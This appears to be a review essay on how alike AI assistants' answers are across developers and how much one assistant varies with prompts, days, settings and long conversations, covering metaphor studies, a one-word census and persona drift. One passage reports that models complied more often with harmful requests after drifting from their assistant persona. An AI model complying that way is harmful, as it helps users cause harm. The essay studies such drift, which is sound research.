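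In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with fifteen models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They had Claude Fable 5 read each answer and record what it compared time to, rather than relying on a plot. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers. The weaver appeared in 13.6 percent, behind the sculptor (18.4) and the pickpocket (16.4). The many rarer metaphors included fires, trains, glaciers and candles. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some answers offered several metaphors.

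Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. The river appeared in 90.2 percent of these answers and weaving in only 3.3 percent, so the two-cluster description fails on the original data too. A two-dimensional plot can easily mislead here, because two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in the new embeddings. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* more cautiously describes two visually prominent regions.

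The correction hardly makes the assistants look more varied, because a single metaphor is even more dominant than the plot suggested. But the example of time makes the assistants look more alike than most topics would. Schaeffer and colleagues tested eleven other topics, including love, travel and food, and only one produced less varied answers than time, as measured by the labelled ideas. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 percent of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

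### Why a similarity score needs a null baseline

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random and found similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of these pairs answer different requests. A blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what more oxygen would do to the air, for example, have no topic in common. Their low similarity is therefore a poor guide to how similar two answers to the same request would be if they contained different ideas.

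An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that two answers to the same request have a similarity of 0.85 on average if they share an idea and 0.70 if they don't, and that answers to unrelated requests score 0.11. If the average over all pairs of answers to the request is 0.80, the share of pairs with a common idea is

(0.80 − 0.70) / (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.67

Someone who wrongly took 0.11 as the score for answers with different ideas would get

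(0.80 − 0.11) / (0.85 − 0.11) = 0.93

The mistake is worse if the average is 0.70. The correct share is then zero, but the wrong baseline gives about 80 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the appropriate baseline from the original answers in two ways. For 50 requests, they used an algorithm to sort the answers into clusters and compared answers from different clusters, which had a median similarity of 0.72. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 assigned each answer a core idea, and they compared answers with different ideas, which had a median similarity of 0.70. Jiang and colleagues had treated 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 32 percent of the pairs in the first comparison and 20 percent in the second exceeded it. Answers with different ideas, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief, can therefore easily score that high.

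Some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2 percent of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the rate for different clusters and 3.1 times the rate for different labelled ideas, but it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that different developers' models agree. For pairs of different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end of that range is about the level found between answers with different ideas.

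Another of the original measurements has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues took the fifty most similar answers to each request from the pool of 1,250 and found that they came from about eight models. If each model's answers were distinct from the others', we would expect all fifty to come from one model. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, we would expect about 22 models, because each of the 25 would have a 12 percent chance of contributing none of the fifty. Eight is between the two, but nobody knows what number to expect from 25 writers with a normal amount in common.

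The most useful comparison would be with people, who might also often choose "time is a river", a very old metaphor that Schaeffer and colleagues trace back to Heraclitus. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to their requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but left the results out because they suspected that language models had written most of what their paid participants submitted.

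### The One-Word Census

One-word answers avoid much of this difficulty because they either match or don't. For the One-Word Census, Parikh gave 96 requests, nearly all like "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than twenty developers. Each model received each request eight times, always in a new conversation without a system prompt. The analysis counts only exact matches, after merging plurals and spelling variants.

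Strong agreement like that on "oak" (95 percent) was fairly common. "Hammer" made up 95 percent of the answers for a tool and "rose" 92 percent for a flower, and in 28 of the 96 categories one answer made up at least 80 percent. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58 percent. The models were most divided over virtues, where "honesty" led with 23 percent. When they could pick any word, "serendipity" made up 46 percent of the answers and the runner-up, "apple", only 5 percent.

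To score a single model, Parikh calculates how surprising its answers are, given the answers of all the other models:

surprisal = −log₂[(n + 1) / (N + V)]

Here N is the number of answers that the other models gave in the category, n is how many of them match the answer being scored, and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 keeps the surprisal finite for an answer that nobody else gave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other models named 790 cheeses of ten kinds, including 699 times "cheddar" and 24 times "gouda". Then "cheddar" scores

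−log₂(700/800) = 0.19 bits

and "gouda" scores

−log₂(25/800) = 5 bits

A model that answers "cheddar" seven times and "gouda" once averages 0.79 bits, while one that always answers "gouda" averages 5 bits. Each additional bit means a model's answers are half as likely among the other models.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional model, averaging 1.00 bits across all categories. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least conventional, averaging 5.30 bits, and the next highest average was 3.68. Small or unusual models are not responsible for the overall agreement, since "serendipity" made up 49 percent of answers among the 87 models from major developers and 28 percent among the other 18.

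The agreement does not depend on the demand for a single word. Parikh repeated the requests without that demand, in case it had forced models into clichés, and took the first answer that each reply settled on. "Oak" still led with 95 percent. The ranking of individual models does partly depend on the demand, since a model's score in the census had a correlation of only 0.58 with its score for the freer replies.

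Models that avoid the most common answer usually agree on the second choice. "Mustard" made up 91 percent of the condiments other than "ketchup", and "Tesla" 95 percent of the inventors other than "Edison". "Mango" made up 77 percent of the fruits other than "apple", so the preference for it shared by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra is much less peculiar than it first appears. Asking for something unusual doesn't remove the pattern. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, "durian" made up 44 percent of the answers and "rambutan" 34 percent. Similarly, when Schaeffer and colleagues studied metaphors, telling a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery spread the embeddings out considerably but produced no statistically significant increase in the number of different ideas.

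Parikh ran 31 of the census's requests on the same 41 models in July and again in September and October 2026. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of answers averaged 0.031 bits per category. Two random halves of the same runs differed by 0.028, which is the noise floor, or the difference one would measure if nothing had changed. The models' answers as a group therefore barely changed in those months.

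### Do people agree as much as assistants do?

Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 of the categories, using a study published in 2004. In that study, psychologists asked American participants to list as many members of each category as they could, and recorded how often each item came first. The most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the people's first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. When people listed trees, 31 percent named "oak" first. When they listed fruits, 14 percent named "orange" first, but the models gave that answer only 3 times in 828.

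The comparison is imperfect because people who are about to write a list may begin differently from a model that gives just one word, and because each model counts eight times and each person once. The gap does not shrink when each model gets one vote. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the most common answer then took 75 percent of the models' votes and 34 percent of the people's. The models' answers were rarely strange, since 92 percent of their votes went to an answer that at least one person had also given. Countries were the one category where people clearly agreed with each other more than the models did. Two thirds of the Americans named the United States, while the models, having no home country, spread their answers over Japan, France and Canada.

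Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, had already found a similar gap with longer answers. They gave 102 people and seven models, each from a different developer, a standard creativity test that asks for new uses for objects such as a fork. They measured distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity, so higher numbers mean more varied answers. The average distance was 0.738 between two people and 0.459 between two models. When they kept only one-word uses, the figures were 0.850 and 0.708. The gap was about half as large, which suggests that some of the models' similarity came from their phrasing.

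Asking for bold and original answers in the system prompt raised the models' distance to 0.576, still well below that of the people. Five Llama models were hardly more alike (0.441) than the seven unrelated models (0.445) on the same objects. With so few models, the test could easily have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that a shared developer adds little to the similarity of ideas in such a task. The models are now old, and nobody has run the same comparison on assistants from late 2026.

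### Do models become more alike over time?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the same kind of creativity test to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared only models that different developers released at around the same time. The average distance between models fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues used, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. To check that no single model was responsible, they recalculated the trend 1,000 times with different models representing each developer, and it was downward every time.

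The larger decline may be partly due to the lists' length or layout. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text, so lists that had become more alike in these ways would also count as more similar. They also had only one answer from each model per request, so they could not measure how much a model's answers to the same request vary.

The census results are less uniform. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have become more conventional from one release to the next, but several recent Claude models have moved away from the common answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98 bits, compared with 1.12 for the older Claude Opus 4.7. After separating small models from large ones, Parikh found no clear overall trend across the six major families.

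### Which models depart from the common answers?

Two versions of a model from the same family can differ widely. DeepSeek V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits, while V3.2 scored 3.23 and was the third most divergent model in the census. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, and V3.2 did so in 7. Their most common answers differed in 40 categories. According to DeepSeek's documentation, V3.2 descends from V3-0324 through further training. Such training can therefore move a model far from the common answers, or towards them.

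Much of the difference comes from how widely V3.2 samples. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, so that a model should give its most probable answer, V3.2 scored 2.03 and V3-0324 scored 1.48. Claude Fable 5's "gouda", by contrast, is a stable preference. Reasoning also appears to make answers more conventional, such as "oak" when a model is asked to name a tree. Of 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers at their default setting, and the average rose from 1.54 bits at that setting to 2.10 bits without reasoning.

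Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models for shared rare answers, to find out whether particular models have more in common than the general consensus. The first test assumed that models are matched at random and flagged 259 pairs. But two models that both tend to avoid the obvious answer will often give the same answer even if they are unconnected. A second test allowed for this tendency and flagged 515 pairs, many of them from the same family. Models also differ in how far down the list of possible answers they go when they avoid the obvious one. A test that allowed for both tendencies flagged no pairs.

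Some pairs of models may still have a special affinity, because a pair shares few rare answers in 96 categories and the test could detect only a very strong connection. When Parikh pooled the pairs by family, models shared more rare answers within families than between them. The difference was 6.01 on a scale that gives rarer matches more weight, whereas the two tendencies alone would have produced 2.66. A model's nearest neighbour came from its own family in 56 of 93 cases, compared with 43 expected. Shared rare answers are therefore some evidence of common origin, whereas a common answer such as "oak" is almost none. Similarly, a classifier can tell two assistants' prose apart even if both compare time to a river.

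### What makes the answers agree?

Assistants from different developers may give similar answers because of distillation as well as convergence, and *Artificial Hivemind* does not establish the causes. Models share web text and a training task, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) names similar post-training methods as another possible cause. Text that assistants have already put on the web may also contribute.

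Parikh's results rule out the simplest explanation, that models name whatever word they have read most often. In only 14 of 96 categories was the most common answer also the most frequent English word among the answers given. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", but it received 4 of 828 votes for a vegetable, and "serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models chose among these answers in proportion to word frequency, the leading answer would receive 12 percent of the votes on average, not 63. Frequency does have some influence, since more frequent words tended to receive more votes within a category. Training data could also have a subtler effect that the test doesn't rule out, because a model could learn how often people give carrots as an example of a vegetable, which differs from how often they write "carrot".

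Base models already have many of these preferences. For each category, Parikh took about six of the most popular answers and checked which one a base model gave the highest probability. That answer was also the assistants' most common one in 56 to 68 percent of the categories, depending on the base model, compared with 17 percent by chance. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that a few words can bring out such preferences. Base models gave varied results when asked only to complete a metaphor about time, but when the "Sure! Happy to help." was put in front, the Llama 3.1 base model produced the river metaphor 87 percent of the time.

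With the same prompt, however, the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models called time a thief in 85 and 76 percent of their answers, respectively. All three models most often described doubt as a shadow and language as a bridge, but their most common metaphors for nostalgia and hope differed. A base model can therefore give one metaphor in most of its answers while other base models usually give a different one. Post-training may also change a model's most common metaphor, as Fortier and colleagues found for some of the Llama metaphors.

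OLMo models are useful for studying this, because their developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Parikh gave the census to the copies of OLMo 3.1 32B:

| Stage of training | Surprisal (bits) | Answers that match the assistants' most common one (percent) | "Serendipity" when asked to pick a word (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 | 23 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.44 | 54 | 14 |
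| Training on preferences between answers | 2.18 | 58 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 57 | 2 |

Supervised fine-tuning makes by far the largest step towards the other assistants. The same was true of the two smaller models for which Parikh had every stage, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Part of this step is just learning to answer questions, which base models often fail to do. When Parikh compared only the probabilities of the popular answers, fine-tuning did not increase the number of categories in which OLMo 3.1 32B ranked the most common answer first, but it raised that answer's share of the popular answers' total probability from 44 to 58 percent. In most categories, fine-tuning seems to strengthen an existing preference.

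Fortier and colleagues tested this idea by adding metaphors to a small set of fine-tuning examples. A single example of a metaphor the model already favoured was enough to make that metaphor dominant, with shares between 48 and 92 percent. A single example that called time a sandwich had no such effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river. However, the model did learn the sandwich metaphor after five to seven copies of the example, so the results don't quite support Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Commercial developers use far larger sets of examples, in which a phrase may easily occur more than seven times.

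Fine-tuning may have introduced the preference for "serendipity", since the OLMo base model never picked the word in 199 attempts. Parikh found it in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of these, which a language model wrote, show an assistant using an imaginary tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity". This is only a correlation, but it suggests how one model's preference for a word could pass to another.

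*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) offers evidence that data shared between developers matters more than any one developer's methods. Samanta and colleagues asked models for random numbers, starting the reply with each of 100 different openings. Base models gave very different distributions of numbers depending on the opening, but after supervised fine-tuning the opening hardly mattered. The fine-tuned model's distribution closely resembled one that the base model had produced with one of the openings. They also found a similar match between the base model of one family and the fine-tuned model of another.

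They chose the matching distribution from the 100 candidates by comparing each with the second family's fine-tuned model, so they already knew where that family had ended up, although they describe this as a prediction. The match shows that different base models contain similar patterns, which fits the idea of shared data, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted which pattern fine-tuning would select.

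The choice of fine-tuning examples affects how much variety a model loses. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of OLMo 3 7B on fifteen kinds of task. One version lost 62 percent of the base model's variety in meaning during supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Another version started from that fine-tuned model and trained on examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. It regained some variety, reducing the loss to 38 percent. Versions that skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning lost 7 percent on average. These figures describe variety within one model, which could fall without the model becoming more like other developers' assistants.

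Even if supervised fine-tuning is the training stage that moves assistants most towards the common answers, we don't know whether the developers made similar choices independently or used the same model's outputs. If two developers fine-tune their models on answers written by the same third model, their assistants may come to agree even though neither was trained on the other's outputs.

Text on the web could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for errors in the programs that detect AI-written text. They estimate that 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Since January 2025 the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year. A new base model is therefore probably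 trained on a great deal of assistants' writing before any post-training. This makes the preferences of recent base models hard to interpret, because they may come from people, earlier assistants or both.

But AI-written pages can't be the whole explanation. The models that Wenger and Kenett tested came out in 2024 or earlier, when far fewer pages contained AI-written text, and their answers were already much more alike than people's. No one has shown that the newer pages made later models more alike, either. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the downward trend they found could come from distillation, shared data or common training techniques, and that their method can't distinguish these causes.

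The evidence shows that many of the common preferences exist before post-training, that supervised fine-tuning usually strengthens them, and that later stages change comparatively little. It does not distinguish the effects of human writing from those of AI writing in the web data, or the effects of independent post-training from those of using the same teacher. To settle a small part of this, Parikh proposes fine-tuning one base model twice, with and without the AI-written examples that contain "serendipity", and checking whether both versions pick the word.

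## How much does one assistant differ from itself?

An assistant given the same open-ended request twice may write a second answer several hundred characters longer than the first. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected repeated answers from 18 models in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Two answers from different models differed in length by 1,511 characters on average, compared with 486 for two answers from the same model. So nearly a third of the difference between models would have appeared even with the same model.

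### A yardstick

One way to allow for this is to divide:

ratio = (average distance between an answer from A and an answer from B) / (average distance between two independent answers from the same model)

A ratio of 1 means that switching from A to B changes the answers no more than asking again does. The maximum mean discrepancy makes the same comparison by subtracting. Qiu and colleagues had at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 requests. Their averages give these ratios:

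| Distance between two answers to the same request | Same model | Different models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 5.1 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 4.8 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 3.1 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 2.2 |
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 1.7 |
| Content, matched sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 1.2 |
| Shared sequences of words (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 1.1 |

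By this measure, the models differ far more in how they lay out and open an answer than in what it contains. The last row is harder to interpret. Its ratio is close to 1 because even the same model rarely repeats a sequence of words, so a second model can't differ from the first much more than the first differs from itself.

To deal with such ceilings, Qiu and colleagues add a third distance, between answers paired at random across all requests and models:

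N = (random − different models) / (random − same model)

N is 1 if different models' answers are as close as repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. N is 0.34 for shared word sequences, which shows that the models' wording is quite distinct. It is 0.905 for embeddings, the highest of all 25 measures. But random pairs are a weak baseline because most of them answer different requests. The same problem made the metaphors about time look so alike. The random distance for embeddings was 0.895, and if a better baseline, such as answers to the same request with different ideas, had given 0.30 instead, N would have been 0.62.

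The variation among a model's own answers, which is the baseline for comparing models, can also change over time. Among fifteen open models from five families, with one release per family and year, repeated answers from the same model became more alike between 2024 and 2026 on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. On one of these, how common a model's words are, the distance within models fell from 0.097 to 0.080 while the distance between models rose from 0.138 to 0.183. The ratio of between-model to within-model distance therefore rose from 1.4 to 2.3. These models were fairly small, and their sizes varied between releases, so the trend may not hold for the leading assistants.

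### Asking again, on another day or at another setting

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured several sources of variation on a single scale. Twice a day for 30 days, Vasilyev asked chatbots to score, from −5 to +5, the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents. The chatbots were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Both runs each day used the same prompt, but the order of the actions changed from day to day.

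| What changed | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt, same day) | 0.27 to 0.39, and 0.55 for Mistral |
| One day and the order of the actions | 0.08 to 0.20 more |
| Another 24 days, leaving out Mistral | 0.06 to 0.14 more |
| The effort setting of Claude Opus 5 | 0.38 |
| The model | 0.67 to 0.88 |

Vasilyev attributes the result in the second row mostly to the new order, since one more day of news can hardly change the verdict on something a president did years ago. The design can't fully separate the effect of the new order from that of the extra day.

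The effort setting made almost no difference here, since the two versions of Opus 5 differed from each other about as much as each differed from itself. But effort greatly changed how often Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed its own code. A setting can change an assistant's working habits without changing its opinions, so a single number for "the effect of reasoning" would be misleading.

### Rewording and reordering a questionnaire

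An assistant's scores on a personality questionnaire can change considerably when the questions are reworded. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave four models a Chinese version of a Big Five questionnaire 100 times, along with three reworded versions. Each trait is scored from 12 to 60. GPT-4o averaged 55.1 for conscientiousness on the original, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 between runs. Its averages on the reworded versions ranged from 48.7 to 57.4, a difference of 8.7 points, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek differed by only 1.3 points on the original.

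Wang and colleagues also tested 60 people twice, two weeks apart, and found correlations of 0.72 to 0.93 between the two sessions. They conclude that models are less stable than people, but their data don't quite support this because they used different measures for the two groups. A correlation measures how steady each person's score is relative to the differences between people, whereas for models they report only the variance between runs. The closest equivalent for models is the share of total variation that comes from differences between models. For ChatGLM3, DeepSeek and GPT-4o on the original questionnaire, this share is about 0.95 for neuroticism and 0.78 for extraversion, compared with correlations of 0.90 and 0.89 for people. Three models are too few for a firm comparison, but these figures don't suggest that models are much less stable than people when the wording stays the same.

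Even the order of the questions can change a model's answers. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave open models two personality questionnaires in 250 random orders, asking one question at a time and keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. They set the temperature to zero to remove most of the randomness. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. For the four models in this comparison with more than 50 billion parameters, rewording each question 100 ways caused more variation than reordering the questions.

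That figure is for single questions. This questionnaire averages about nine questions for each Big Five trait, so if the shifts were independent, the standard deviation of that average would be about 0.1 (0.3 divided by the square root of 9). It would be larger if an order that raises one answer tends to raise the others too. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behavior. This goes further than their evidence, because they measured self-descriptions, which poorly predict how a model answers users.

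They also found that reasoning before answering usually made the answers more variable, including those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. They suggest this happens because the model produces a different justification each time, which leads it to a different answer. In the census, however, reasoning made one-word answers more conventional, so its effect seems to depend on the task.

### System prompts, surroundings and language

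A role in the system prompt can make a model's answers more or less consistent. In the same study, models told to act as a Buddhist monk varied less than the default assistant, and models told to act out a profile of schizophrenia varied more. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had six models play patients and fill in a clinical questionnaire in 50 runs. For five of the models, the standard deviation of the scores was 2 to 4 percent of the mean. Without a role, the models' scores spread over nearly the whole scale, mainly because the models differed from one another. Researchers who compare assistants only in assigned roles could therefore miss much of the difference between them.

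Incidental details in the prompt also affect an assistant's personality scores. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), scores barely changed over five neutral trials but shifted when the prompt described a location or an event. The size of the shift depended on the framework used to run the model as an agent. Conscientiousness scores generally fell by 4 to 6 points across locations with CAMEL, but by nearly 20 points in several locations with AutoGen.

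There is less evidence about the effect of switching languages. Vasilyev cites a 2024 study by Moore and colleagues in which models' answers were fairly consistent across languages, paraphrases and formats, but less so on controversial topics. We can't tell from this whether switching languages changes an answer more than asking the same question again does.

### Changes behind the same name

Users of a commercial assistant can't always tell whether they are still using the same system. Vasilyev found three changes during the month. The largest was in Mistral's chatbot, after the company moved the account to a new interface. Comments on the presidents' actions became almost three times as long, and average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. The average distance between its scores and those of the other chatbots fell from 0.85 to 0.51. Mistral had probably started running a different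 system under the same name, but someone who compared assistants before and after the change might have concluded that its model was converging with its competitors.

The other two changes were harder to notice. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end of its training data instead of the usual January, and its comments were 16 percent longer. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave unusually neutral judgments. At the higher effort setting, 14 percent of its scores were zero, compared with at most 2.5 percent on other days. Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed, and Vasilyev does not know the cause. Price and colleagues point out that changes in hardware or in how the provider batches requests can also alter a model's behavior.

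Successive releases of an assistant can differ very little or a great deal. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites an older study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores stayed stable over about four months and two versions. However, two DeepSeek releases were far apart in the One-Word Census. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) compared models, including different sizes from the same family, as judges of other models' answers. On every benchmark with data, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were closer to each other than models from different developers were on average, and so were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The distances within a family still varied a lot between benchmarks.

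### Drift in long conversations

An assistant can also change during a single conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis* using activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard. They then subtracted the average activations in these roles from the default assistant's average. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant manner.

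Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The models drifted only slightly from the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but much further when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. This held for all three models tested, whichever of the three other models played the user.

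The results suggest that an assistant's character shifts mostly in response to the user's latest message, rather than because the conversation has grown longer. That message alone accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model in a therapy-like conversation may stay far from its usual manner mainly because the user keeps sending that kind of message, although what the user writes also depends on what came before.

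The axis is an internal measure, so users may not see a shift along it, but it is somewhat related to behavior. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, the model complied more often if its first reply was further from the assistant end of the axis (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52).

Models can also drift at different speeds. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in Gemma 3 4B that normally accompanies role-play and storytelling. It appeared in 4.3 percent of ordinary assistant replies, but in up to 23 percent when users expressed stress. In some of these replies, the assistant became theatrical and added stage directions. The pattern appeared immediately in Gemma but developed over several turns in Llama 3.1 8B. A test with one message per conversation could therefore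 show a difference between the two models that a longer test would not.

A model's self-ratings are a poor way to detect drift. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-ratings of models given strongly expressed personas changed by an average of only 0.2 points between turn 6 and turn 18, while observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed those personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the format of the instructions.

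### The agent that stopped being Paul

In February 2026, an agent named Paul changed character much more abruptly. Paul ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5, and automatic "heartbeat" messages prompted it to check whether there was anything to do. When its user greeted it on the chat service Discord, the agent referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could send messages there. It went back to talking as Paul after the user contradicted it.

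Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had gradually displaced the persona. But the failure never occurred in 46 tests that kept Paul's description in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident. The source code showed that the failure occurred because the software included the description only at the start of a session, while the earlier conversation remained on later turns.

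Fraile Navarro then ran sessions with and without this fault. When the description was missing after the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one sign of failure, such as speaking of Paul as another person. None of the 20 sessions that kept the description did. One heartbeat was enough to cause the failure, and fifteen did not make it more likely. However, when a person had a substantial conversation with Paul first, the agent remained Paul in all 20 sessions, even without the description. Putting the description back at the point of failure also restored Paul in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it.

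The change wasn't always visible. In a later test, 18 agents had returned to normal conversation after the user corrected them, but only one answered as Paul when asked who was speaking, while all 17 agents that had kept the description did. These counts use a revised coding scheme, but the original gave similar results (none of 18 and 15 of 17). The experiments covered one model and one persona, so we don't know how common such reversions are. They do show that a transcript may not reveal which character is answering, so a comparison of assistants should record the system prompt on every turn.

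### What counts as the same model?

How much a model differs from itself therefore depends on what we hold fixed. In Vasilyev's scores, different models typically differed by almost 0.8 points. Claude and Gemini differed from themselves by about 0.33 when given the same prompt on the same day, so the distance between models was roughly 2.3 times as large. When the same model was tested 25 days later with the actions in a different order, the distance within a model was about 0.54, and the ratio fell to 1.4. Mistral's system changed during the month, and its chatbot came to differ from its earlier self by about 1.0, more than most of the chatbots differed from one another.

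The two later ratios are slightly too low, because the distance between models comes from answers given on the same day with the actions in the same order. A fair comparison would vary the day and the order between models as well as within them.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that we measure how often assistants A and B ask a clarifying question in four contexts:

| Context | A | B |
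|---|---|---|
| Travel | 20% | 30% |
| Cooking | 30% | 40% |
| Programming | 50% | 60% |
| Legal questions | 60% | 70% |

On average, A asks in 40 percent of cases and B in 50 percent. This 10-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation of A's rate across contexts, which is about 18 points, but B asks more often than A in every context.

A pooled comparison ignores context. A's rate in one context differs from B's rate in another by 23.3 points on average, the same as the average difference between A's own rates in two different contexts, so the ratio of the two differences is exactly 1. Without knowing the context, it is hard to tell which assistant a rate came from.

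A paired comparison holds the context fixed, so A and B differ by 10 points each time. If we estimate every rate from 100 conversations, two estimates for the same assistant in the same context will differ by about 5 points by chance, and the ratio is about 2. With 10,000 conversations per context, chance differences shrink to about half a point and the ratio rises to about 19. A report that gives a ratio based on rates or averages should therefore also give the number of conversations used to estimate them.

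Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. The paired comparison shows that a company that replaced A with B and kept the same customers would get ten more clarifying questions per hundred conversations. The pooled comparison shows that this change is small compared with how much A already adapts to its context.

The same thing happens with real data. In the study by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek's average extraversion score varied by 8.4 points, from 43.7 to 52.1, depending on the wording of the questionnaire. Its average lead over GPT-4o was smaller, at 7.0 points, but DeepSeek scored higher on all four versions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Only 24 to 52 percent of the variation in Big Five self-reports came from differences between models, yet the models' ranking stayed highly consistent across conditions,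 with an agreement of 0.83 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

### The precedent of authorship verification

Scholars and forensic linguists face the same problem in authorship verification, when they decide whether a particular person wrote a disputed text. Nobody writes every letter the same way, so they collect several texts by the suspected author, rather than just one, to see how much that person's writing varies. They also collect texts of the same kind by other people, because two business letters may resemble each other just by being business letters.

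The impostors method combines the two comparisons. It repeatedly picks a random set of features, such as the frequencies of certain words, and checks whether the disputed text is closer to the suspected author's known writing than to any of the other writers' texts. The more often the suspected author's writing is closest, the stronger the evidence that they wrote the disputed text.

To compare assistants this way, we would treat B's behavior as the disputed text, A's behavior under many prompts as the known writing, and other developers' assistants as the impostors. B meaningfully resembles A if B's behavior falls within A's own range and is closer to A's than the other assistants' behavior is. Authorship verification aims to establish who wrote a text, but two assistants could pass this test without sharing any origin.

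The test may be too easy if A is very variable. If A is sometimes curt and sometimes chatty, depending on the prompt, almost any other assistant would fall within its range. Comparing A with other assistants besides B helps a little, since a match with B means nothing if the others match equally well. A better test would require B to vary in the same way as A, not just by the same amount.

Suppose a third assistant, C, asks clarifying questions in 60, 50, 30 and 20 percent of cases in the same four contexts. C has the same average and spread as A, so the two look identical in a pooled comparison. But C asks most often in the travel context, where A asks least. In a paired comparison they differ by 30 points on average, three times as much as A and B. If we subtract each assistant's average from its rates, A and B have identical patterns (−20, −10, +10 and +20), and C has the reverse. An assistant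 whose behavior varies a lot with context is therefore harder to match than a uniform one, as long as the variation is systematic. If the variation is random, there is no pattern to match, and the objection stands.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, measured how much of the variation is systematic. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive, concrete or masculine a word seems, with five ratings per word, and split each rating into parts:

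rating = overall average + word + model + (word × model) + noise

The word term is the part of a rating that the models share, and the model term is one model's general tendency to rate high or low. The word × model term is how a particular model departs from the others on a particular word. If we replace words with contexts, A and B differ only in the model term, and A and C differ only in the context × model term.

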